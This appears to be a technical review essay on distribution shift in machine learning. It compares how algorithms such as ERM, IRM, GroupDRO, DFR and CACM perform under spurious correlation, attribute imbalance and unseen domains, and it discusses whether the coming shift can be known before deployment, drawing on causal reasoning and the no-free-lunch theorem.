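DomainBed mostly tests one kind of shift. In six of its seven datasets, the domain changes the look of the images but probably not the right label, and the hidden domain has an attribute value that is absent from the training data. In the seventh, Coloured MNIST, the relation between colour and label differs between domains. IRM is designed for this kind of shift, but it scored 51.8% there, no better than ERM. With hyperparameters chosen on data from the hidden domain, IRM rose to 70.2% and ERM to 58.5%. IRM could exploit the difference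 between domains, but only with tuning data that a developer usually lacks.

GroupDRO also means something different here. Sagawa and colleagues form groups from the label and the attribute, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give more weight to whole domains with a high loss. In the pneumonia example, weighting by domain would raise the weight of all of hospital B's patients, both the 8,100 healthy ones and the 100 with pneumonia, so the link between hospital and disease would remain.

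### Building one kind of shift at a time

A ready-made dataset usually contains several shifts at once, so it is hard to tell which of them an algorithm can handle. Wiles and colleagues therefore started from datasets with known attributes and sampled from them to produce each shift separately. In dSprites, a set of simple drawings, the label was the shape (heart, ellipse or square) and the attribute was the colour (red, green or blue). All nine combinations were equally common in the test set.

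For a spurious correlation, they kept all images with the chosen pairings of shape and colour, such as red hearts, green ellipses and blue squares, and added N images from the uncorrelated distribution. N had to be at least 1, because otherwise the training data would fit the task of predicting colour just as well as the task of predicting shape. For attribute imbalance, they kept all images with some colours but only N images with the others. Setting N to zero made this a shift to unseen attribute values. They used the same method on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, labelled by whether they contain tumour cells. To correlate hospital with label, they kept only tumour images or only healthy images from each hospital, apart from the N extra images.

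They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets, using five random seeds. The methods included different network architectures and pretraining, which means first training the network on another dataset, here ImageNet's labelled photographs.

| Shift | Best overall | Also helped | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Images translated by CycleGAN | Pretraining, standard augmentation | Pretraining did not help on Camelyon17 |
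| Attribute imbalance | Pretraining | CycleGAN, most domain generalization methods, standard augmentation | Results varied between datasets |
| Unseen attribute values | Pretraining, standard augmentation | DANN, CycleGAN, other augmentation | Augmentation or DANN led on Camelyon17; a vision transformer or a simple fully connected network led on iWildCam |

A plausible reason for CycleGAN's lead under spurious correlation is that every colour is common in that training set, so CycleGAN has many examples for learning to turn a red heart into a blue one. If blue is rare, it has few blue images to learn from, while pretraining supplies general knowledge of images from other data. The comparison is uneven, though, because CycleGAN needs attribute labels and pretraining needs a large second dataset.

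The "best overall" column also depends heavily on the choice of datasets. Four of the six show simple shapes or toys under controlled conditions. Under the shift to unseen values, pretraining led on those four but on neither of the two real-world datasets, Camelyon17 and iWildCam (photographs from wildlife cameras). The baseline was a standard network that already oversampled rare combinations, so the reported gains come on top of any gain from balancing.

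The outcome could change completely even when the images and the kind of shift stayed the same. The methods differed when the networks had to name shapes in unseen colours. But when Wiles and colleagues swapped the label and the attribute, so that the networks had to name colours on unseen shapes, every method scored almost perfectly. Colour is presumably so easy to recognise that the networks did not rely on shape. A developer who knew only that the target would contain unseen attribute values could not have predicted whether the choice of algorithm would matter.

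The effect of augmentation similarly depended on what the images showed. Random colour changes were essential on two of the simple-object datasets but harmful on Camelyon17. Inverting the images helped on dSprites but hurt on iWildCam. With smaller training sets, the hand-designed augmentations did poorly, while pretraining and CycleGAN still helped.

### New attribute values against changed correlations

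DomainBed's emphasis on unseen domains suggested to other researchers why so few algorithms had beaten ERM there. In 2022, Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, separated two kinds of shift and tested 16 algorithms on both. They consider features z that do not determine the label, such as the hospital. Diversity shift comes from values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions:

½ ∫ |Pₛ(z) − Pₜ(z)| dz.

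Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but have a different relation to the label:

½ ∫ √(Pₛ(z) Pₜ(z)) Σ_y |Pₛ(y|z) − Pₜ(y|z)| dz.

Each quantity lies between 0 and 1. For the hospitals, the integrals become sums. In the reversed target from the first example, hospital A's share of the scans rises from 18% to 82%, and the chance that one of its patients has pneumonia falls from 50% to 1.2%. The opposite happens at B. The diversity shift is 0 and the correlation shift is 0.37. If all target scans come from the new hospital D, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0. Under the exact definitions, attribute imbalance is neither kind of shift. If hospital C grows from 2% of the scans to a third and its pneumonia rate stays the same, both quantities are 0, even though a network may do badly on hospital C's scans.

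The comparison covered four datasets dominated by diversity shift (PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17) and three dominated by correlation shift (Coloured MNIST, CelebA and NICO, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles in different contexts). An algorithm gained a point for each dataset where its mean accuracy was above ERM's error bar and lost a point for each where it was below. The table lists nine of the 16 algorithms.

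| Algorithm | Points, diversity shift | Average accuracy (%) | Points, correlation shift | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | 71.1 | −1 | 61.4 |
| MMD | +2 | 69.7 | −1 | 68.5 |
| SagNet | +1 | 70.4 | −2 | 62.0 |
| ERM | 0 | 70.5 | 0 | 63.1 |
| CORAL | 0 | 69.5 | −1 | 61.5 |
| IRM | −1 | 70.3 | 0 | 73.0 |
| VREx | −1 | 70.0 | +1 | 71.7 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | 68.9 | +1 | 63.7 |
| DANN | −2 | 69.6 | −3 | 59.7 |

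On points, no algorithm beat ERM under both diversity shift and correlation shift. RSC, MMD and SagNet beat it under diversity shift. RSC mutes the features that a network relies on most, and SagNet discourages reliance on image style. GroupDRO and VREx, which penalises differences in loss between domains, beat it under correlation shift.

The accuracies support this division less well. MMD's score rose by two under diversity shift although its average accuracy was 0.8 percentage points below ERM's, because a loss of 4.3 percentage points on Terra Incognita counted no more than a gain of 0.2 on PACS. Under correlation shift, its score fell by one although its average accuracy was 5.4 percentage points above ERM's. ERM's error bar on PACS rounds to zero, so CORAL and SagNet each raised their score by one there with a lead of only 0.1 percentage points.

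The wins under correlation shift all come from one artificial dataset, Coloured MNIST, where VREx scored 56.3%, GroupDRO 32.5% and ERM 29.9%. On CelebA and NICO, VREx and GroupDRO stayed within ERM's error bars. IRM had the best result on Coloured MNIST, 60.2%, but scored below ERM on CelebA. Ye and colleagues also tuned on test-domain data for Coloured MNIST and CelebA but on training-domain data for three of the four diversity-shift datasets, so the correlation-shift and diversity-shift results differ in more than the type of shift. They leave open whether the results show a compelling pattern across datasets with the same kind of shift.

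### Where balancing helps

In practice, models often perform poorly on rare classes or rare combinations of label and attribute, but the datasets in DomainBed and OoD-Bench had few examples of this. Yang and colleagues tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets with this problem, including photographs, online comments, clinical notes and chest X-rays. They tried 16 random settings for each algorithm and reran the best setting with three random seeds. Their main results assume that the developer has no attribute labels, so methods designed for groups use classes instead. GroupDRO, for example, minimises the loss on the worst class.

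The table compares ERM's worst-group accuracy (100% minus the worst-group error) with the best result among the 16 alternatives for which the authors list scores in this setting.

| Dataset | Shifts that the authors identify | ERM | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69.1 | 89.0 (DFR) |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6 | 74.1 (class resampling) |
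| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Spurious correlation | 82.1 | 85.1 (reweighted CRT) |
| CheXpert (X-rays) | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7 | 75.8 (DFR) |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | Class imbalance | 80.4 | 84.0 (three algorithms) |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 66.8 (three algorithms) |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-rays) | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 68.7 (focal loss) |
| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | Unseen attribute values | 76.8 | 78.2 (CRT) |
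| Living17 (new subtypes of animals) | Unseen attribute values | 27.7 | 33.1 (reweighted CRT) |

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms help under spurious correlation and class imbalance, help little under attribute imbalance and make no progress on unseen attribute values. The results fit the first three claims well. On CheXpert, even simple class resampling raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.3%, whereas on MIMIC-CXR no algorithm gained more than 0.1 points. The claim about unseen attribute values is a little too strong, because four algorithms gained between 3.4 and 5.4 points on Living17.

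DFR and CRT, which did best on average, train the whole network normally and then retrain only the last layer on balanced data. To find out why this works, the paper balanced the training of either the network's features or its final classifier. The table gives the change in average worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in percentage points.

| What they balanced | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attribute values |
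|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Under a spurious correlation, an ERM network has usually learned features of both the bird and the background, but the last layer gives the background too much weight. Retraining that layer is enough to correct this. If an attribute value is rare, the network may never have learned good features for it, and a new last layer can't supply them. This is consistent with the small gain from balancing the features, although 1.1 points is weak evidence for any explanation. If an attribute value is missing altogether, no form of balancing can add it.

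This pattern also reconciles the study's results with those of DomainBed, where almost nothing beat ERM. In six of the seven DomainBed datasets, an entire domain is missing from the training data, and Yang and colleagues found no progress in that setting either.

### How the metric changes the winner

All these gains are in worst-group accuracy. A hospital might care more about precision, the share of positive diagnoses that are correct, since each false alarm leads to more tests. A model can have better worst-group accuracy than another but worse precision. In the table below, the first model is from the pneumonia example and relies on the hospital. The second is hypothetical, has learned to ignore the hospital, and has an error rate of 15% in every group. Both diagnose the same 10,000 patients.

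| | Relies on the hospital | Ignores the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 40% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy | 95.4% | 85% |
| Correct diagnoses of pneumonia | 895 | 850 |
| False alarms | 351 | 1,350 |
| Precision for pneumonia | 72% | 39% |

The second model does much better on the rare group, pneumonia patients at hospital B. But healthy patients outnumber sick ones nine to one, so even a moderate error rate on healthy patients produces more false alarms than correct diagnoses.

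Yang and colleagues found the same conflict among their trained models. On the datasets they plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy also did better on a test set with groups of equal size, but their worst-case precision was lower, and the relation was nearly linear. An algorithm that leads in worst-group accuracy will therefore tend to trail in worst-case precision, even on the same dataset with the same shift, so the developer has to decide which errors matter before asking which algorithm is best.

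### More groups, and text instead of images

Waterbirds and CelebA have only two classes and two attribute values each. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) examined what happens with more of both. They redrew 12 image collections in 20 visual styles each, such as clouds or Chinese painting, and used eight of the collections to compare ERM with six methods for balancing data or protecting the worst group. In each experiment, they picked K classes and K styles and gave every class one main style. For each class, they kept all the images in its main style and a fraction μ of the images in each of the other styles.

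The ranking of the methods depended on both numbers. When μ was small, methods with access to group labels generally did better, and undersampling the groups sometimes beat everything else by a wide margin. As μ grew, the methods came to perform about equally well. With 12 classes and 12 styles, no method without group labels clearly beat ERM on any of the eight datasets.

The paper attributes this last result to diversity, because a network that sees each class in many styles may learn to rely less on style. A simpler explanation, which could also contribute, is that adding styles makes the spurious correlation much weaker and leaves less for a special algorithm to correct. With μ at 10%, about 91% of the images in a class have its main style when there are two styles. With 12 styles, the share drops to 48%, because the 11 minority styles together outnumber the main one.

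More groups also make worst-group accuracy a less reliable measure. Suppose a model classifies 80% of images correctly in every group, and the test set has 20 images per group. With four groups, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be around 70%. With 144 groups, as in the experiments with 12 classes and 12 styles, it will typically be around 55%, although the model is no worse. On the hardest collections, Mussard and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies close to zero, where most of the methods were hard to tell apart.

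Text classifiers face a similar shift when their training data come from several sources. For instance, a hospital that deliberately collects notes about drug abuse will have far more positive examples than one that takes a random sample. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested 18 algorithms on this problem in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, using two collections of clinical notes and one of hate speech. In the training set, 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of those from the other were positive. In the test set, these proportions were reversed. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five random seeds.

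| Algorithm | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Undersampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Oversampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| LISA (blends selected examples) | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| DFR | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| CORAL | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| GroupDRO | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
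| DANN | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Class-conditional DANN | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Undersampling came first or tied for first on all three datasets. The invariance methods did not consistently improve on ERM. This is unsurprising for DANN and CORAL, which assume similar class frequencies in every domain, because the frequencies differed widely across these sources. Class-conditional DANN avoids this problem by comparing only texts with the same label, but it did no better. The toolkit extends DomainBed, so its GroupDRO, like DomainBed's, may weight whole sources instead of combinations of source and label, which would explain why it gained nothing.

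Conditions here favoured resampling, since there were only two sources and two labels, both equally common overall, and the authors tried only one direction of the shift. They point out that balancing gets much harder with hundreds of rare attribute values, such as medical conditions, because the rarest one limits how much data is left. Their scores also aren't comparable with those of Yang and colleagues, because the two studies apparently define groups differently. In their experiments, the worst-group accuracy of a fixed model changed steadily with the strength of the correlation in the test set, which would not happen if each group were a fixed combination of label and source.

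### Could the changing rankings be noise?

Even if all the algorithms were equally good, different ones would come first on different datasets by chance, and the best choice would seem to depend on the shift. Many of the differences above are small enough that chance could plausibly explain them.

Some of the differences between algorithms in Yang and colleagues' study may be due to chance. Class reweighting gives each class the same total weight, so it has no effect when the classes are already the same size. That seems to be true of Living17, where ERM and class reweighting both scored 27.7% with a standard deviation of 1.1. Class resampling should then have almost no effect either, yet it scored 31.4%, which is 3.7 points higher. The gap could come from luck in the hyperparameter search, since the three seeds only measure how much the result varies after the settings are fixed. Several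 of the smaller leads in the study, including those on MetaShift and ImageNetBG, are within 3.7 points.

Giving every algorithm the same number of trials does not tune them all equally well. Suppose only a tenth of an algorithm's possible settings work well. Sixteen random trials will miss all of them about 19% of the time, making the algorithm look worse than it is. ERM has fewer hyperparameters than most of its competitors, so this probably affects it less.

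Some reversals, however, are far too large to be noise. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned both methods on the hidden domain, IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points on Coloured MNIST and lost to it by 5.6 on DomainNet. They repeated the entire study, so their error bars include chance variation in the hyperparameter search, and the largest of the four was 1.6 points. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, JTT beat ERM by 18.7 points on CheXpert and lost by 9.3 on CelebA. This reversal is probably real too, but the kind of shift doesn't obviously explain it, since both datasets have unbalanced classes and CelebA has the spurious correlation that JTT is meant for.

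The agreement between independent studies is also hard to attribute to chance. Yang and colleagues, Mussard and colleagues and Tan and colleagues used different data and networks, and all found that simple balancing matched or beat more complicated methods under spurious correlations. Invariance methods did not reliably improve results in DomainBed, OoD-Bench or the DeconDTN experiments. When Mussard and colleagues gave the algorithms unlabelled images in the target's style, a variant of DANN called CDAN came first on all five of the collections they tried, each with 25 pairs of source and target styles. They compared CDAN with only two other methods and a model without adaptation, but noise alone would be unlikely to produce such a consistent winner under one kind of shift.

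A developer can get much of the benefit of matching the algorithm to the dataset by using one good algorithm throughout. Across the 12 datasets of Yang and colleagues, ERM had an average worst-group accuracy of 59.9%. DFR, used on every dataset, reached 66.2%, and CRT reached 66.1%. Oracle selection, which takes the best test score on each dataset, would have reached 68.6%, so DFR achieved almost three quarters of oracle selection's gain over ERM. The remaining 2.4 points probably overestimate what better matching could add, because some of the best test scores were partly due to chance.

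## Can anyone know before deployment which shift is coming?

No one can tell from the training data alone which shift is coming, because the same data can precede very different shifts. Suppose a classifier has to sort drawings into two equally common classes. In the training data, the shape matches the class in 75% of the drawings and the colour matches it in 90%. On new drawings from the source, a classifier that goes by colour scores 90% and one that goes by shape scores 75%. These scores stay the same in the target if shape and colour are as reliable there. But if the colour matches the class in only 10% of the target drawings and the shape is as reliable as before, the colour classifier scores 10% and the shape classifier still scores 75%.

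Using both features doesn't help. If shape and colour err independently, they point to different classes in 30% of the source drawings, and colour is right in three quarters of those cases. The most accurate classifier for the source therefore always follows colour.

The right choice depends on a belief about the target. Let p be the probability that the colour stays 90% reliable, and suppose the only alternative is a fall to 10%. The two classifiers have the same expected accuracy when

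0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.75,

which gives p ≈ 0.81. The developer should go by colour only if she is more than 81% sure that it will hold. The threshold also depends on how bad the alternative is. If the colour could fall only to 50%, where it carries no information, the threshold would be 62.5%. More drawings from the source would not help her estimate p.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Jiang and Teney cite the no-free-lunch theorem as the reason algorithm selection has no universal solution. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that for any two learning algorithms, each has the lower expected error on, loosely speaking, the same number of possible problems. The error is measured only on inputs that did not occur in training.

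*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) works through a case with eight possible situations. Three unseen scans, each either pneumonia or healthy, would be such a case because there are eight ways to label them. Any algorithm's predictions are all right under one labelling, wrong on one scan under three, wrong on two scans under another three, and all wrong under the last. If all eight labellings are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error of one half. The general argument in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) pairs each distribution on which a classifier does well with an inverse one on which it does badly.

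The result depends on giving every labelling the same weight, but it doesn't imply that real problems are distributed that way. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions. He mainly concludes that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is used on. Without an assumption about this alignment, one can't justify picking the algorithm with the lowest error on held-out data, as cross-validation does, over picking the one with the highest.

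Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems share a lot of structure, which they measure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. If labels are random, the chance that a program could save even 20 bits on them is below 1 in 500,000. Real labels compress well, and neural networks also favour simple patterns. As a test, Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained a small network designed for photographs on them. The network did well although the tables had no spatial structure. They conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle many kinds of problem.

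Wolpert had already objected that showing that real problems are unevenly distributed does not establish which algorithm suits them. Goldblum and colleagues partly meet this objection by naming a specific kind of structure and showing that networks are biased towards it, but this does not settle the choice between colour and shape. Both targets are simple, so ruling out random labellings leaves both possible, and a preference for simplicity may even favour colour. Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish problems that a learner can't solve from test data that come from another distribution. They calculate that if a developer uses 20,000 validation examples to choose among 100 million models, validation and test error will differ by less than 3.4 percentage points with 99% probability. That guarantee requires both sets to come from the same distribution. A developer who validated on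 drawings from the source would choose the colour classifier, however many drawings they used.

Jiang and Teney extend the reply by arguing that real distribution shifts aren't arbitrary either. This is plausible, since hospitals change scanners more often than the relation between the lungs' appearance and disease reverses. But supporting the claim would require comparing many shifts that actually happened, because evidence that datasets share structure doesn't show that shifts do.

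### Models that tie on the source and differ on the target

In the colour example, every successful training run on the source produces a colour classifier, and all of these classifiers fail in the same way if the colour changes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a different problem, in which a training procedure can return many models that do equally well on held-out source data. They call such a procedure underspecified. Some of these models may work in the target while others fail, and the procedure provides no basis for choosing between them.

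They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model, in which infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D. Here β is the number of people an infected person infects per day, and D is the number of days the infection lasts. Early case counts determine this rate but not β or D separately. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2, so the two versions fit the early data equally well. At the peak, however, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first version and under 5% in the second.

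Large networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, all starting from the same network pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives mean accuracy (%) on ordinary and altered images and the standard deviation between copies (percentage points).

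| Test images | ResNet-50, mean | ResNet-50, deviation | BiT, mean | BiT, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |

If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2.4 points means the best and worst of 50 copies typically differ by about 11 points on pixelated images. Accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted which copies would do well on the altered ones. Pretraining on far more data raised the averages but did not remove the differences between copies.

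D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar test on ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks, again identical except for the seed, varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The researchers also checked how closely two of the networks' estimated probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. The results for the two networks were nearly the same on the four camera types used in training but clearly different on the fifth.

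This adds a second unknown for someone choosing an algorithm. Even if they forecast the shift correctly, the same algorithm can produce a good or a bad model for that shift depending on the seed. But when several models tie on the source, a developer can choose the one that suits the target without losing source accuracy, whereas choosing the shape classifier loses 15 points. D'Amour and colleagues found signs that developers can often build in the right preferences without losing accuracy on the source.

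### What must hold before generalisation is possible

If the target could be anything, no algorithm can guarantee good results on it. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) defines what the developer has to assume instead. E_avail is the set of available training domains, and E_all is the larger set on which the model has to work. A feature φ is any number that a network computes from the input. Its variation V is the largest difference between any two domains in the feature's distribution within the same class. Its informativeness measures how much its distribution differs between classes, taking for each pair of classes the domain where the difference is smallest.

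They call a problem learnable if there is a threshold δ and a function s such that every feature with an informativeness of at least δ satisfies

V(φ, E_all) ≤ s(V(φ, E_avail)).

The function s must be increasing, be at least as large as its argument, and approach zero as its argument does. This means an informative feature that barely varies between the training domains must also vary little between all the others.

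The drawings show how demanding this is. Suppose there are two training domains, and in both of them 90% of the first class and 10% of the second are red. Colour doesn't differ between the domains, so its variation is zero. In the target, only 10% of the first class is red, which raises the variation over all domains to 0.8. Since s(0) has to be zero, no function s fits and the problem is unlearnable. If instead 80% of the first class and 20% of the second are red in one of the training domains, the variation over the training domains is 0.1. The problem can now be learnable, but s(0.1) must be at least 0.8, so the definition gives little assurance about any feature that varies as much as colour.

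Raising δ to exclude colour doesn't help, because it would exclude shape as well. In these two domains, the informativeness of colour is 0.6 and that of shape is 0.5.

Ye, Xie and colleagues prove that, for a classifier that combines its features linearly, the worst loss over all domains exceeds the worst loss over the training domains by at most a constant times s(V), where V is the variation of the classifier's features in training. This gives a reason to prefer features with low variation, as invariance methods do. But the function s depends on domains the developer hasn't seen, so she can't get it from the training data.

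### Using knowledge of how the data arose

The best way to predict a shift is to know how the data were produced. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they considered cancerous. Someone who knew this could have predicted the shift, because the deployed network would help make the diagnosis and would often be given images of lesions that no doctor had marked yet.

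The images and labels would not have been enough to make this prediction. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) points out that the joint distribution of inputs and labels does not determine which features cause the label, so even infinitely many training examples can't identify those features. Knowledge of the task sometimes can, by ruling out some of the processes that could have produced the data.

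In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) connect the direction of cause and effect to the kind of shift. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect is independent of how often each cause occurs, so a change in how common the causes are is no reason to expect the mechanism to change too. They also assume that no hidden variable affects both the cause and the effect.

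When the input causes the label, P(Y|X) is the mechanism. A change in the distribution of inputs should not change P(Y|X), so the developer should expect a covariate shift. An example is predicting how cells splice genetic material from the DNA sequence, because the splicing machinery may be much the same in species with different sequences. When the label causes the input, the mechanism is P(X|Y), and a change in the class frequencies produces a label shift. Recognizing handwritten digits is an example, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image.

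In medicine, the shift to expect can depend on where the labels come from, even if the scans are the same. If the labels come from a laboratory test for an infection, the disease causes the cloudy patches on the scan, so the developer should expect a label shift after a winter with more infections. If the label is a radiologist's reading of the scan, the image causes the label. A change in the patients should then produce a covariate shift, while a hospital with stricter radiologists would produce a Y|X shift.

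The causal argument helps decide whether to correct for new class frequencies, which in the earlier example removed errors under a label shift but added them under a covariate shift. It supports making the correction when the labels come from a laboratory and a bad winter causes the shift.

However, the argument fails if the hospital selects its patients by their scans. Suppose clinics start referring people because their scans are cloudy. The disease still causes the cloudiness, but the shift is now the covariate shift from the earlier table. Pneumonia rises to 30% of the patients, and the share of pneumonia patients with cloudy scans rises from 84% to 98%, so the class frequencies and P(X|Y) both change. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that such selection can change both. The developer therefore needs to know how patients reach the hospital as well as what causes what.

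### Matching the constraint to the causal graph

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, apply causal reasoning to attributes. Many invariance methods add a penalty that makes the network's features independent of the attribute, either overall or within each class. Kaur and colleagues assume that the features worth using, such as the appearance of the lungs, cause the label, as they do when a doctor diagnoses from the scan. Under that assumption, the right version of the penalty depends on why the attribute is correlated with the label. The examples in the table are invented.

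| Relation of attribute to label | Example | Independence that the useful features satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Brightness varies between scanners, regardless of the diagnosis | Overall and within each class |
| Causal | A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia circles the patch on the scan | Within each class |
| Confounded | A protocol makes doctors diagnose pneumonia more readily and also prints a mark on each scan | Overall |
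| Selected | A study takes most pneumonia scans from one hospital and most healthy scans from another | Within each class |

Across all patients, cloudy lungs and circles are correlated because both are associated with a diagnosis of pneumonia, so penalizing that correlation would push the network to ignore the cloudiness. Among patients with the same diagnosis, cloudiness and circles are unrelated, so a penalty applied within each diagnosis makes the network ignore only the circles.

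The printed mark, by contrast, is unrelated to the lungs across all patients. But among those diagnosed with pneumonia, patients with the mark tend to have clearer lungs, because the protocol led doctors to diagnose milder cases. Requiring independence within each class would therefore remove useful information about the lungs.

Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence constraint is valid for all of these relations. For any algorithm that relies on one fixed constraint, there is some dataset on which its error rate changes with the correlation between attribute and label. This gives a theoretical reason for the inconsistent rankings in OoD-Bench. Their own algorithm, CACM, requires the user to specify how each attribute is related to the label, and adds the corresponding penalty.

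They compared CACM with ERM and 14 other algorithms on three image collections. The first, Coloured MNIST, has the same structure as the colour and shape example, and its best achievable accuracy is also 75%. The second, small NORB, shows toys under different lighting and from different directions. For the third, Waterbirds, the table gives worst-group accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Shift | ERM | Best of the other 14 | CACM |
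|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, colour (causal) | 30.9 | 50.0 (IRM) | 70.4 |
| MNIST, rotation (independent) | 61.9 | 62.5 (CORAL) | 62.4 |
| MNIST, both | 25.2 | 49.3 (IB-IRM) | 54.1 |
| NORB, lighting (causal) | 65.5 | 66.7 (IRM) | 85.4 |
| NORB, direction (independent) | 78.6 | 80.4 (Mixup) | 80.5 |
| NORB, both | 64.0 | 64.2 (MLDG) | 69.6 |
| Waterbirds, background (causal) | 66.0 | 78.5 (DANN) | 84.5 |
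| Waterbirds, background and weather | 37.0 | 64.7 (Mixup) | 70.5 |

Knowing the relation helped most when the attribute was correlated with the label. When the attribute was independent of the label, CACM did about as well as the best competitor, and on MNIST about as well as ERM. These results probably show CACM at its best, because Kaur and colleagues built most of the shifts themselves, and so knew the correct relations, and because they tuned every algorithm on validation data with the same distribution as the target.

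### When the causal graph is uncertain or several shifts combine

A developer rarely knows the graph that well. Kaur and colleagues show that data can be used to test whether an attribute is independent of the label. But when the useful features also differ between domains, no test on the observed data can distinguish a causal relation from a confounded or selected one. The developer then has to specify which relation holds, and may be wrong.

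Kaur and colleagues also measured how much accuracy their method loses when the graph is wrong. On NORB with changed lighting, the correct constraint required independence within each class and each domain, because the domains contained different toys. It reached 85.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 79.7% when the constraint left out the domain, 76.2% when it left out the class, and 72.7% when it left out both. All three incorrect constraints still beat ERM, which reached 65.5%. But when Kaur and colleagues increased the weight of an incorrect penalty, accuracy fell below 40%. They could avoid such weights because their validation data resembled the target. A developer without such data would have less protection against a wrong graph.

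Several shifts at once make the task harder. In the last version of Waterbirds, half of the training images and all of the test images had weather effects. ERM's worst-group accuracy dropped by 29 points and CACM's by 14. GroupDRO's fell from 70.4% to 53.1%, but even the 70.4% was well below the 90.5% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for Waterbirds. The code builds on DomainBed, so GroupDRO may have weighted whole domains here. CACM can apply a separate penalty for each attribute the user lists, but Kaur and colleagues note that it can't remove the influence of an unobserved attribute.

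Even a perfect graph would identify which correlations could break without giving the probability that they will. Someone who knows that colour does not cause the class still has to estimate p, because the colour classifier is 15 points better if the correlation holds.

### Preparing for the worst group

A developer can avoid estimating p by changing the objective to worst-group accuracy. In the drawings, each combination of class and colour is a group. The colour classifier gets every drawing right in the two groups where colour and class match and every drawing wrong in the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The shape classifier scores 75% in all four groups, so it is the better choice by this measure whatever the value of p.

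For this reason, Jiang and Teney use worst-group error as their measure. With it, the two buyers of the pneumonia model would get the same recommendation, even though their patients had opposite mixes.

The objective still contains assumptions about the shift. Like GroupDRO's guarantee, it covers only mixtures of the groups that the developer has defined.

She can't get around this limit by listing every attribute she can think of. Ten attributes with two values each and two classes make 2,048 groups, which leaves fewer than five scans per group on average in a dataset of 10,000. She has to pick a few attributes, and to do that she has to forecast what might change. This is easier than a full forecast because she doesn't have to predict the direction or size of the change.

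Protection against the worst case also lowers accuracy if the feared shift never comes. The two pneumonia models from the discussion of precision give a rough idea of how much. One relies on the hospital, and the other ignores it and has an error rate of 15% in every group. The table counts errors per 10,000 scans, with pneumonia in 10% of the scans in every target.

| Target | Relies on the hospital | Ignores the hospital |
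|---|---|---|
| Same mix of patients as the source | 456 | 1,500 |
| Half of each class from each hospital | 1,720 | 1,500 |
| Reversed mix | 2,984 | 1,500 |

If the mix will either stay the same or reverse, ignoring the hospital leads to fewer errors on average only when the chance of a reversal is above 41%. Ignoring it also leads to fewer errors if the hospital becomes uninformative, as in the second row, even if the correlation doesn't reverse.

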